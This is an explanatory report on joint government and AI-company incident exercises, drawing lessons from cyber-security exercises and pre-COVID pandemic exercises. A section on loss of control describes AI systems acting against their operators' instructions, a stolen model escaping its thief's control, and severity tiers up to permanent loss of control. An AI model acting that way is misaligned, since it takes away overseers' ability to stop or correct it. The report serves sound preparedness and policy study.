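# Joint government and company exercises for AI incidents: what they have shown and who should do what

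## What is a joint AI incident exercise?

A joint AI incident exercise is a rehearsal in which government officials and AI company staff work through a fictional emergency involving an AI system. The emergency may be an attack on the system, misuse of it, or the system acting outside its operator's control and causing or threatening harm. Hospitals, fire services and armies have rehearsed emergencies for decades, but the practice is new in AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first such exercise with AI companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts took part in the four-hour session at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

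In an invented example of a joint exercise, a dozen people sit around a table at a ministry, including a cyber-security official, a health official and two employees of an AI developer. A facilitator, who runs the discussion without taking sides, tells the players that criminals are using the developer's newest model to break into hospital networks. They quickly agree that the developer will block the accounts it can identify and the ministry will warn other hospitals. The facilitator then hands out an inject, a piece of new information that forces a decision. The break-ins are continuing from new accounts, and ambulance dispatchers in four cities turn out to rely on the same model. Someone has to decide whether to switch it off for everyone. The developer's head of security says the decision is hers because the model runs on her company's servers, the health official says it is his because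 patients may die either way, and neither can point to a document that settles who decides.

Real sessions can look much like this. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyber-attacks.

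### What each format can test

The hospital session is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles say how they would respond. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the main US doctrine on exercises, distinguishes such discussions from exercises in which people act in real time. The difference is clearest when we compare how each format handles the disputed decision about whether to suspend the model.

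A tabletop exercise can reveal that two people both believe a decision is theirs. According to the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice* (2024), a British government guide, a tabletop takes hours rather than days and needs relatively little preparation. But players only describe what they would do. If one says "I would ring the company's duty officer", nobody makes the call, so the exercise doesn't test whether the number is current or whether the duty officer has the authority to wake the chief executive.

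In a functional exercise, the official actually makes the phone call. Staff use their real procedures and communication channels under time pressure, but they move no equipment and change no live system. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), places the focus on management, direction, command and control. Evaluators compare what people do with what the plan required. They can time the approval to suspend the model and see whether the ministry's and the company's procedures work together. They still cannot tell whether the suspension would stop the criminals or how the ambulance dispatchers would cope.

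Only a full-scale exercise tests that, because it moves real people and resources, usually across many organisations. In an exercise for an AI incident, engineers would withdraw a running service and dispatchers would fall back on paper and radio. A company has reason to refuse to withdraw a service with paying customers, so the exercise would more likely use a copy set up for the day.

A competitive wargame adds an opponent who reacts. Two or more teams play under fixed rules, and each team's moves change the other's situation. This format can show whether a decision still works after the opponent responds. For example, the criminals might move to another company's model an hour after the suspension. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played five turns of a crisis over a Russian drilling platform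 near Svalbard, with ChatGPT choosing Russia's moves under a structured prompt. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) objects to games played entirely by language models, arguing that wargaming is a method for studying how humans think. The human players' choices in the Svalbard game are still evidence about people, so the objection applies only to Russia's moves, which are evidence about ChatGPT.

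### From inject to after-action report

In larger exercises, a small staff supports the facilitator. Controllers keep a timed list of injects and hold some in reserve in case play stalls. Other staff speak for organisations that did not come. If the AI developer is absent, one of them has to guess what the developer would say, so the exercise yields no evidence about the developer. This is the clearest argument for holding such exercises jointly.

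Right after play ends, the players hold a debrief (called a "hotwash" in HSEEP), and the controllers and evaluators hold their own. Notes from both go into an after-action report, which records what happened and what needs correcting. Under HSEEP, the report comes with an improvement plan that lists a responsible party and a timeline for each correction. For the hospital session, an entry might record that the plan does not specify who decides on suspension, and make the ministry's and the developer's lawyers responsible for settling this by March.

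Who may read such a report is a delicate matter, since the developer may have told the table about a weakness in its own safeguards. The usual tool is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels with which the sender of information tells recipients how far they may pass it on. CISA adopted the current version, 2.0, in November 2022, as its page *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* records. The labels work as follows:

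| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only those who took part in the original exchange, unless the sender permits more |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Only people inside the recipient's organisation |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and those who depend on it for cyber-security information, where they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community of peers and partners, but not through public channels |
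| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The protocol has no legal force. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits federal agencies to respect the labels on information that companies share voluntarily, "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". A company's lawyer will examine that exception closely before letting an engineer share anything. Confidentiality also limits outside scrutiny. CISA did not disclose what incident the Reston players simulated, which Axios calls standard practice, so outsiders can judge the exercise only by what its participants chose to disclose.

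### Three kinds of AI incident

In an attack on an AI system, someone tampers with a model or steals its weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. The developer's security staff are most likely to notice an intruder, although intelligence agencies may see one coming. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses three written scenarios to judge how ready the US government is. The scenario about theft suggests that agencies could pick up a foreign power's communications about the plan. Before the theft, the developer can lock down its servers and the government can help. Afterwards, both can do very little because nobody can recall a copied file. The paper concludes that preparation for theft should focus mostly on prevention.

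In a misuse incident, the AI system works normally but someone uses it to harm others, as the criminals do in the hospital session. The first sign can appear at the hospital, which sees an intrusion but can't tell that a model helped, or at the developer, whose analysts see odd requests but don't know what came of them. Neither has much to act on until they share what they know. The developer can then block accounts or suspend the model, the hospital can disconnect its network, and the police can look for the people responsible.

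Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop it. Wasil and colleagues argue that researchers at the company are often among the first to see early warning signs, while officials learn of them second-hand, through company reports, interviews, whistleblowers or the tests that government institutes run on new models. In 2024, when they wrote, companies gave those institutes access only voluntarily. In their scenario, some employees see the danger coming but do not know whom in government to call. This is a thought experiment, not evidence of how companies behave, but an exercise could easily check whether employees know whom to call. Wasil and colleagues propose that the government halt development of the system and secure its weights within 48 hours. In practice, the developer's own engineers would have to do both,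 and they could do so only if they still controlled their servers.

"Loss of control" has no settled definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use. The one in a US Senate bill covers a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, while the one in an international consensus statement from Singapore requires that humans have no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues sort cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. Joint exercises are most useful for bounded cases, because a deviation may need little more than a competent engineer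 and a notification, and no response is possible after a strict loss of control.

The three kinds of incident can also overlap or be hard to tell apart. Wasil and colleagues raise the possibility that a stolen model escapes the thief's control, and a hospital under attack sees much the same thing on its screens whether a criminal or an unsupervised model is behind it. If an exercise's briefing tells players which kind of incident they face, they don't practise working that out, which is a hard part of the response.

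### Who holds the logs and the switch

The developer is in a strong position in these examples because it hosts the model. Customers send requests over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents, and they receive only the answers. The developer therefore holds the model's weights, the logs of what each account asked for and when, and the access controls, which let it cut off one customer or all of them.

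A government has none of these unless the company hands them over, by choice or because the law compels it. An official can issue an order, but somebody at the company has to carry it out. In June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend two models three days after their launch, and users heard nothing until they had lost access, according to Ragan's *A sudden federal directive makes your AI playbook vulnerable*, an article for corporate communications staff. Although the government had helped test one model's safeguards and develop the other, it still had to act through the company.

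This arrangement does not work for an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights and run them on their own or rented machines, where the developer can neither see logs nor revoke access. The developer can take down its download page, but that does not affect copies already made. Wasil and colleagues observe that nobody can "unrelease" stolen weights, and the same is true of weights that a company published on purpose. If the criminals in the hospital session had used an open-weight model, the two players would have been arguing over access that the developer had no way to cut off. The people able to help would have been the cloud companies renting computers to the criminals and the hospitals' own network staff, and an organiser thinking of hosted models might not have invited either group.

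### Training, testing and discovery

An organiser might run the hospital session to train people, test a plan, or discover unforeseen problems. The purpose determines what the facilitator does when both players claim the decision. If it is training, she stops the argument and explains who decides. If it is testing the plan, she stays quiet while an evaluator notes whether anyone consults the plan and whether it contains an answer. If it is discovering unforeseen problems, she lets the argument continue and may make it worse with an inject that no plan covers.

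Official guidance tends to group these purposes together. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) defines an exercise as a process to "train for, assess, practice and improve performance", and older UK government guidance on business continuity lists validation, training and testing side by side. But the Emergency Planning College (2016), a British training body, puts them in order, with training people first and exercising the plan second. Interspill's *Crisis Exercises*, a paper for an oil-spill conference, says that one exercise cannot serve several needs, whatever the budget. That seems too strong as a rule about what people can learn in an afternoon, but it is a sound limit on what an organiser may claim afterwards.

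When experienced players who know one another do well, their success is weak evidence for the plan, because they can work around a bad one. A plan may also do well because the people who wrote it designed the scenario around it, in which case the result doesn't show how the plan would handle surprises. When untrained players do badly, an evaluator cannot tell whether the fault lies with them or with the plan, which is a good reason for the College's rule. A session that reveals a dozen previously unknown faults may leave its players less confident than before, even though finding faults is what the organisers wanted.

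Even events labelled "tabletop exercises" can have different purposes. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon with 14 senior company executives, whose stated aim was to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. That is a legitimate aim, but it differs from testing an incident plan.

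Most published evaluations rely on what participants said about themselves. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after a pandemic tabletop in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 percent of participants agreed that they were better prepared. This measures confidence at the end of a session. *Evaluation of a cross-border field simulation exercise on the response to outbreaks* reports two surveys of participants in a 2019 field exercise at Namanga, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. Soon after the exercise, 60.7 percent of respondents said that they understood emergency roles better and 56.8 percent that their organisation was better prepared. In 2022 the figures were 93.9 and 45.6 percent. Only 57 people replied the second time, probably the keener ones, so the changes over time may mean little. Still, far more of them said that they had learned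 something than said that their organisation had become better prepared.

Better evidence requires a real emergency soon after an exercise, which is rare. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* examines a mass-casualty terrorist attack that came within two months of health-service exercises. Responders told the researchers that the exercises had exposed a few basic faults and that, with those resolved, they could concentrate on getting blood to patients on the night of the attack. The benefit they described depended on someone fixing the faults in the short time before the attack.

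## What have joint cyber-security exercises taught?

Governments and companies have practised responding to cyber-attacks together for two decades, long enough to check whether anyone fixes the faults that exercises uncover. These exercises are also a close precedent for AI, because in both fields a company often owns the affected system and holds most of the evidence.

The armed forces started earlier, in June 1997, when the Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff directed a five-day exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified briefing, describes it as the first large-scale test of the military's response to an attack on its information infrastructure. It also tested how well the Department of Defense could work with other branches of government during an attack on national infrastructure. The scenario included hostage seizures and special operations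 raids, according to the National Security Archive, a non-governmental group at George Washington University that published records of the exercise. The briefing lists significant vulnerabilities in defence information systems and deficiencies in the response to a coordinated attack.

### Who runs the exercises

Four later series divide the work between government and industry in different ways. The US government runs Cyber Storm itself, through CISA, roughly every two years. In this functional exercise, players stay at their own workplaces while a control team at CISA's headquarters manages the simulated attack. The April 2024 edition, Cyber Storm IX, lasted three days and involved more than 2,200 people from 35 federal departments and agencies, more than 100 companies, 13 states and 11 partner countries. In the scenario, a fictional group exploited badly configured cloud services and did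 most of its damage to food and agriculture.

Staff from cloud providers were available to answer players' questions but received considerably fewer than they expected, according to CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). Many customers were also surprised by how little a provider can see of what they store on its servers. CISA acknowledges that the low number of questions is ambiguous, because some organisations had not yet discovered the cloud problem when play ended and others may have been able to handle it alone.

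The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is responsible for the reliability of the electricity grid, runs an exercise called GridEx every two years. It does so through its information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), an organisation through which companies in one sector exchange warnings. In the latest edition, GridEx VIII, organisations across the continent practised their own emergency plans at the same time on November 18 and 19, 2025, and executives took part in a tabletop exercise on November 20. APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned American utilities, counted more than 370 participating organisations, 48 percent more than in 2023. The 2023 edition drew more than 15,000 people, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*.

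*GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (RTO Insider, 2026) reports that the 2025 GridEx scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. In a recommendation reproduced in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, NERC calls for better communication between the reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across whole regions, and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which utility executives deal with the government. It also wants military bases and the power industry to work out together how much the bases depend on the grid.

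The financial sector leaves even more of the work to industry. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade association, organises Quantum Dawn, having taken on the continuing programme at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. The department, the Treasury and the FBI have all taken part as players, according to SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn Cybersecurity Exercises*. For the latest edition, in November 2025, SIFMA (2026) reports some 1,000 participants, including staff from more than 100 financial institutions. Over three days, they took part in a tabletop exercise and held discussions inside each firm. The scenario combined a Category 5 hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, a failure of market infrastructure and a cyber-attack attributed to a state, all at once. The cut cable gave participants the most trouble. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026) concludes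 that dependence on a few telecommunications and technical suppliers can be the main factor in the resilience of the whole sector.

Locked Shields, by contrast, is a contest in technical defence that NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has run every year since 2010. Teams protect simulated power grids, air defences and voting systems while a live opposing team tries to break in. They also have to handle legal questions, public communications and national-level decisions, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 people from 41 countries took part in April 2026.

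Companies mainly contribute skilled people. The Latvian telecommunications group LMT supplied nine employees, seven of whom defended systems for the winning Latvian-Singaporean team, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The win is good evidence that these employees can defend a network under attack, but much weaker evidence of how LMT would behave in a crisis, because engineers on a national team do not have to ask their employer's lawyers what they may tell the government.

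### One finding, from 2006 to 2024

The Cyber Storm exercises let us track one fault over eighteen years. DHS ran the first in February 2006 with more than 100 organisations from five countries. Two committees of senior federal officials coordinated the response. The first finding in DHS's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006) was that people in government and industry needed to better understand when these committees would activate and what would follow. DHS also found that responses were timely and well coordinated where procedures were clear and players fully understood them. This suggests that the problem lay more in the procedures and people's knowledge of them than in the players' competence.

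Nextgov's *Cyber Storm finds weaknesses* (2006) quotes Paul Kurtz, who headed an association of cyber-security companies, as saying that the results "affirm what many of us already knew was a problem". If he was right, the exercise could justify its cost only by getting somebody to act on the problem.

Two years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, independently examined what DHS had done about the lessons of the 2006 exercise. DHS had completed 43 of 66 corrective steps, started 16 and planned 7, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog agency cites flaws in DHS cybersecurity program* (2008). By then it had already held its second Cyber Storm, as GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) notes, so it rehearsed again with at least 23 corrections unfinished. Completing about two-thirds of the steps is a real and unusually well-documented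 effect, but it doesn't show whether the people who were confused in 2006 would have been less confused in 2008.

The government later replaced much of this system. It published a National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016, and a presidential directive named lead agencies for different parts of the response. Under the new system, a group of officials convened by the National Security Council can recommend forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which brings the agencies together for a single incident.

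Players in Cyber Storm IX tried out this system in April 2024, and CISA reported that federal coordination mechanisms "are not well understood". Most participants had shared information with CISA but did not know what the government would do with it or what help they could expect in return. The officials recommended forming a Coordination Group, but the exercise ended before players could see it fully at work. Both public bodies and companies still had questions about what the group would do.

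The agencies also disagreed about how serious the simulated attack was. CISA and its partners rated it "High", while the National Security Council's group thought its size called for "Severe". Some important agencies had no staff to spare for the rating. Staffing had been a problem in 2006 too, when one of the two committees had too few technical experts and borrowed help from the government's computer emergency team. That team was then less able to do its own job of sharing information.

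The fault was not fixed by 2024. Officials had written a plan and assigned roles, but the people who would need the plan had not gained a lasting understanding of it, and every revision makes some of their knowledge out of date. CISA was preparing another revision when it published its 2024 findings.

The finding may also recur because the players keep changing. Cyber Storm's organisers recruit newcomers. The 2018 edition brought in car makers and other manufacturers, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* web page, and the 2024 edition concentrated on food and agriculture because earlier ones had neglected it. People at their first exercise are likely to find federal coordination confusing however good the plan is. This could explain some of the companies' uncertainty, but not why federal agencies disagreed over the rating or failed to staff it.

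Similar complaints appear in the other series. *SIFMA releases after-action report on Quantum Dawn IV financial sector cyber exercise*, published by Inside Cybersecurity, says that the consultants who evaluated the exercise recommended defining public agencies' roles more clearly. GridEx VII, in 2023, led to a recommendation that governments and industry coordinate better in a large crisis, and two years later NERC again asked for better communication. The wording varies too much to prove that these are all the same problem. Still, AI exercises will probably run into similar difficulties, since they recur in sectors with far more practice.

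### Documented effects and organisers' claims

The largest effect anyone attributes to these exercises is the creation of a new military organisation. The National Security Archive credits Eligible Receiver 97 with leading directly to the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command, and with informing the Marsh Report, an influential study of how to protect critical infrastructure. Other events of the period may also have contributed, so the direct link is hard to verify, but outsiders can at least observe that the organisation was created.

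Many claims about later exercises are much harder to check. According to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, a representative of a state agency said that Cyber Storm had improved the agency's posture "tenfold", which is praise rather than a measurement. NERC's follow-up to GridEx VII is more useful because it describes actions. Daily Energy Insider reported that participants in the executive tabletop had met again and agreed on the recommendations, that some companies had begun to carry them out, and that NERC's ISAC was drawing up an action plan. An auditor could later check what came of each of these, as GAO did with Cyber Storm.

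There is little evidence from real events. In 2023, players in Quantum Dawn VII had to cope with the loss of a critical supplier. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* calls this scenario timely because the financial sector had recently lost several critical suppliers. The organisers chose a danger that firms really face, but this does not tell us whether practice helped. Some of the losses may have come before the exercise, in which case firms could have learned from them directly. Isolating the value of practice would require comparing how quickly players and non-players recovered from the same loss. Even then, the comparison would overstate the benefit if better-prepared firms were the ones that volunteered. The health-service study of a terrorist attack was weak, but it did at least include responders' views on what had made a difference on the night.

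### Where AI has entered the scenarios

AI has so far appeared in these series mostly as a tool for attackers or as part of the background. Locked Shields added "AI-driven narratives" in 2025, along with injects about quantum computing and a scoring system that rewards collaboration, according to its organisers in CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). After the 2026 edition, a CCDCOE representative told the defence publication Janes that the exercise's most novel lesson for cyber-security concerned AI, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (2026). This remark to a journalist carries less weight than an evaluated finding.

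SIFMA lists AI-enabled disruption among the emerging threats its scenarios reflect, but none of the four events in its 2025 scenario was the failure of an AI system. CISA has scheduled Cyber Storm X for autumn 2026. The announcement mentions AI risks among several new challenges, alongside geopolitics and compromised network equipment, so it is unclear whether players will have to deal with an AI system.

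In NATO's 2026 Cyber Coalition exercise, about 1,800 people spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries' infrastructure. The organisers excluded AI to avoid ethical and security complications, according to Head Topics' *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026). Their caution is understandable, but it meant that players did not practise against the faster attacks that a senior NATO official was warning about at the same event.

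Existing exercises need little redesign to include attacks that criminals carry out with AI, because the victim sees an ordinary intrusion. A scenario in which the model itself is at fault requires someone to play the developer, which the newer exercises built around AI systems are meant to provide.

### What carries over to AI

The lessons that apply most readily to AI incidents are mundane. In Cyber Storm IX, some organisations found that their main communication channel had stopped working and that they had no documented backup. Others did not know whom to contact outside the organisation. Participants recommended a backup channel and an emergency contact list covering lawyers, press officers, senior leaders, suppliers and government partners. An AI developer and a ministry could draw up such a list in a week.

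The contact list would also have to cover intermediaries. Many players bought their cloud services through resellers and had no direct contact at the provider. Similarly, a hospital may use an AI model inside another company's software and have no relationship with the model's developer. In an emergency the hospital would call the software company, which would have to know whom to call at the developer.

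Fear of liability is also a problem in AI, and probably a worse one than in cyber-security. Cyber Storm players said that lawyers and executives slowed their reports because admitting to an incident could damage the company's reputation or expose it to legal claims. The players also had little reason to hurry, since they received no follow-up after reporting. Most of them were victims of an attack, whereas a developer that reports harmful behaviour by its own model may be admitting that it caused the damage. Rules that protect victims who share information may therefore not reassure the developer. An exercise could test this by asking the company's real lawyer to approve the wording of a report within a time limit.

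Sector coordination carries over only in part to AI incidents. Sector information-sharing centres (ISACs) give the government a quick way to warn thousands of companies, but players from these centres complained about the handling rules. Sometimes a centre passed sensitive information from one member to the government, which then barred it from telling its other members. An incident involving a widely used model could affect banks, hospitals and power companies on the same day, and each sector's centre would see only its own part. In the first Cyber Storm exercise, players treated most attacks as separate events even though a single campaign was behind them. In an AI incident, the developer may be best placed to notice the connection.

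The cloud providers in Cyber Storm IX explained that they design their services so that they cannot look into customers' data and programs, which leaves customers responsible for detecting intrusions. An AI developer that hosts its model, by contrast, has logs of its customers' requests. Organisers who copy a cloud scenario and replace the provider with an AI developer would therefore give the developer too little information and its customers too much responsibility.

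Repairing an AI model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A software vendor can often find the faulty code, correct it and distribute a patch, and customers can check whether they have installed it. A model's behaviour comes from training, and its developer usually cannot point to a line of code that produced a harmful action. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but the behaviour may return under conditions that nobody tested. If a scenario ends when the developer announces a fix, the players skip the hard question of what evidence should persuade them to switch the model back on.

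Finally, one developer may supply all the victims of an AI incident. The closest parallel is the cut cable in Quantum Dawn VIII, where many firms lost a shared service at once. But players in an AI exercise may face the choice from the hospital session of whether to suspend a model that other customers depend on, while nobody in Quantum Dawn VIII had to decide whether to cut the cable.

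## Did pandemic exercises improve the response to COVID-19?

Pandemic exercises are the best available test of whether rehearsal changes what happens later. Britain and the United States both held large ones in the four years before COVID-19, and many of the documents are now public. The fullest account is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), by its chair, Baroness Hallett, a retired judge. She had the legal power to make ministers and officials give evidence. She concludes that the exercises exposed many of the faults that mattered in 2020, and that governments corrected too few of them.

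### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus took place in Britain on 18–20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, according to the exercise report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). They came from 13 government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, the groups in which councils and emergency services plan together. Most participants communicated by email and telephone from their usual workplaces, while ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

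The exercise began in the seventh week of a "swan flu" pandemic. The virus was expected to affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it, so players had to cope with the peak without one.

Public Health England, then the national public health agency, judged the command structures "a sound basis" for a response but found the country's plans, policies and capability insufficient for a severe pandemic. No document gave an overview of the response. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some bodies arrived without a plan, relying on their staff's memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic.

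The hardest questions concerned hospitals. On the first day, players considered rationing hospital care according to who was most likely to benefit, but nobody had prepared a public explanation. That morning, a health body's practice message had assured people that the UK was "well prepared for Swan Flu". The health service also proposed freeing beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that the care system could support them.

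Public Health England drew 22 lessons from the exercise, including the need for an overall plan, emergency changes to the law, research into how the public would react, and extra capacity in hospitals, social care and the handling of the dead.

Ministers discussed the results in February 2017. The Prime Minister, Theresa May, described pandemic influenza as the greatest risk the UK faced, but according to Hallett, nobody mentioned the central finding that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. The ministers agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. Officials set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month to carry out the work, but its work plan included none of the three.

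The ministerial committee never met again. The Board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but that April ministers told their colleagues that there was more to do and promised an update in early 2019. The Board then did not meet for a year from November 2018. It met on 23 January 2020, just after the Chinese authorities had locked down Wuhan.

By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Scotland kept its own count and had 8 incomplete when the pandemic began. For comparison, the US Department of Homeland Security completed about two-thirds of its corrections within two years of the first Cyber Storm, although many of those corrections may have been easier to make.

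The UK Government's *Annex A* describes progress more favourably, stating that the government took action on all 22 recommendations. This is compatible with Hallett's figures because officials can act on a recommendation without finishing the work, though an unfinished surge plan is of limited use in a pandemic.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion on 13–16 August 2019, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar earlier that year. This functional exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private-sector partners in health care. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of bird flu in China and flew home with it. Participants joined the scenario 47 days after doctors identified the first American case, in Chicago. Forecasters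 in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

The main finding was that federal plans made HHS the lead agency for a flu pandemic, but it could not assign tasks to other departments or pay them for their help. FEMA can do both after a hurricane, with money from a disaster fund, but players did not know whether the law allowed the fund's use for a disease. HHS and FEMA also kept their information in separate systems and sent separate briefings to the White House, so people were unsure which briefing was official.

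HHS estimated that it would immediately need more than $10 billion in new money, and that delay would let other countries buy up the available supplies. It found that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough of almost anything it would need, including N95 masks, syringes and vaccines. Players did not understand how the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industrial output, to get more of these supplies.

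These predictions proved largely accurate. In March 2020, Congress passed emergency funding, and the President declared an emergency under the disaster law and put FEMA in charge of the federal response. The government abandoned the arrangement that the exercise had shown to be inadequate, but only after the virus was spreading across the country.

HuffPost reported, citing a New York Times investigation, that the Trump administration took little action on many of the exercise's lessons. There was not much time to act. HHS finished a draft report in October 2019 and the final one in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19, and no government could have built mask factories in five months. But officials had known about part of the problem for much longer. HHS designed the exercise because the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had shown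 that the country needed to prepare for emergencies that FEMA did not lead.

### Event 201 and Dark Winter

Companies took part as players in Event 201, a tabletop exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held in New York on 18 October 2019. The players included executives from Johnson & Johnson, Lufthansa, Marriott and NBCUniversal, and senior officials from the American and Chinese disease-control agencies. They acted as an advisory board during a pandemic caused by a fictional coronavirus, which spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in eighteen months.

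Afterwards, the organisers made seven recommendations. They wanted governments to agree with companies in advance how to use corporate logistics and other capabilities in a pandemic, to enlarge international stockpiles of medical supplies and to keep trade and travel going. They also called for more vaccine manufacturing capacity and for governments and media companies to work together against false information. None of the participants could commit a government to any of this, and COVID-19 was spreading within about two months, so Event 201 provides almost no evidence on whether joint exercises improve a response.

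The timing of Event 201 led to a conspiracy theory that its organisers had known what was coming. In January 2020, the Johns Hopkins centre said in a statement that the exercise had not been a prediction. The idea survives, for example in *The Next Pandemic Children and Project Pegasus*, where the Substack writer biologyphenom asks whether a British exercise in 2025 was a "prelude" to a real pandemic, given that Event 201 came just before COVID-19.

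A simpler explanation is that the organisers chose a likely danger. The SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and the later outbreaks of MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had made another coronavirus outbreak an obvious scenario. The World Health Organization (WHO) included both diseases in its research priorities in 2017 and 2018. Health agencies also hold exercises so often that one is likely to fall shortly before any real outbreak.

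There is a stronger case that Dark Winter, an older American exercise, changed policy. In June 2001, former officials and other public figures simulated a smallpox attack on the United States in which vaccine quickly ran short. Within months, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed would have been a powerful motive even without the exercise, though people often credit it for the order. Dark Winter may have helped most by identifying something specific to buy just before money became available.

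### Why the faults remained

One explanation is that governments rehearsed the wrong emergency. The Cygnus scenario began with the virus already widespread, so players could not practise stopping it early. In October 2020, a minister said in the government's defence that Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways of preventing widespread transmission (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020). Hallett found that no British exercise before COVID-19 had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

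The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, rejecting several witnesses' claim that nobody could have foreseen COVID-19. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, gave a more practical defence, saying that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than her unit had.

British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016, in Exercise Alice. The scenario began with three MERS patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. The players discussed quarantine and asked how South Korea had managed its own outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including planning how to scale up testing, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health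 never assigned the actions to anyone, according to Hallett, and never completed the briefing or the planning for quarantine.

Alice involved a much smaller outbreak than COVID-19, but it led officials to ask several of the right questions four years before the pandemic. The choice of scenario therefore explains only part of the failure. It helps explain why Britain had no system for mass testing, but not why social care was still unprepared after Cygnus tested it. In the United States, the findings about masks, money and authority applied to a coronavirus just as well as to flu.

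Secrecy also did damage. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, obtained the Cygnus report only through another body's legal action in 2020, and did not learn that Alice had taken place until autumn 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". Nurses' representatives and private care-home providers were also unable to learn from Cygnus, although the exercise had raised the prospect of hospitals sending patients into their care.

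PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* quotes a former senior government source as saying that one reason for the reluctance to publish the Cygnus report was that "frankly it would terrify people". The public saw the report only after someone leaked it to the Guardian in May 2020, according to BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020). In the United States, HHS restricted the Crimson Contagion report to people who needed to know until September 2020, when it released the report in response to a freedom of information request.

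Yet the people best placed to correct the faults already had the findings. Matt Hancock, who became Health Secretary in July 2018, knew about Cygnus and the Readiness Board, and told the inquiry he found it "reassuring" that the Board existed. Publication might have led someone to ask him how often the Board met. Hallett is rightly cautious in calling the lack of openness a "possible cause" of inaction.

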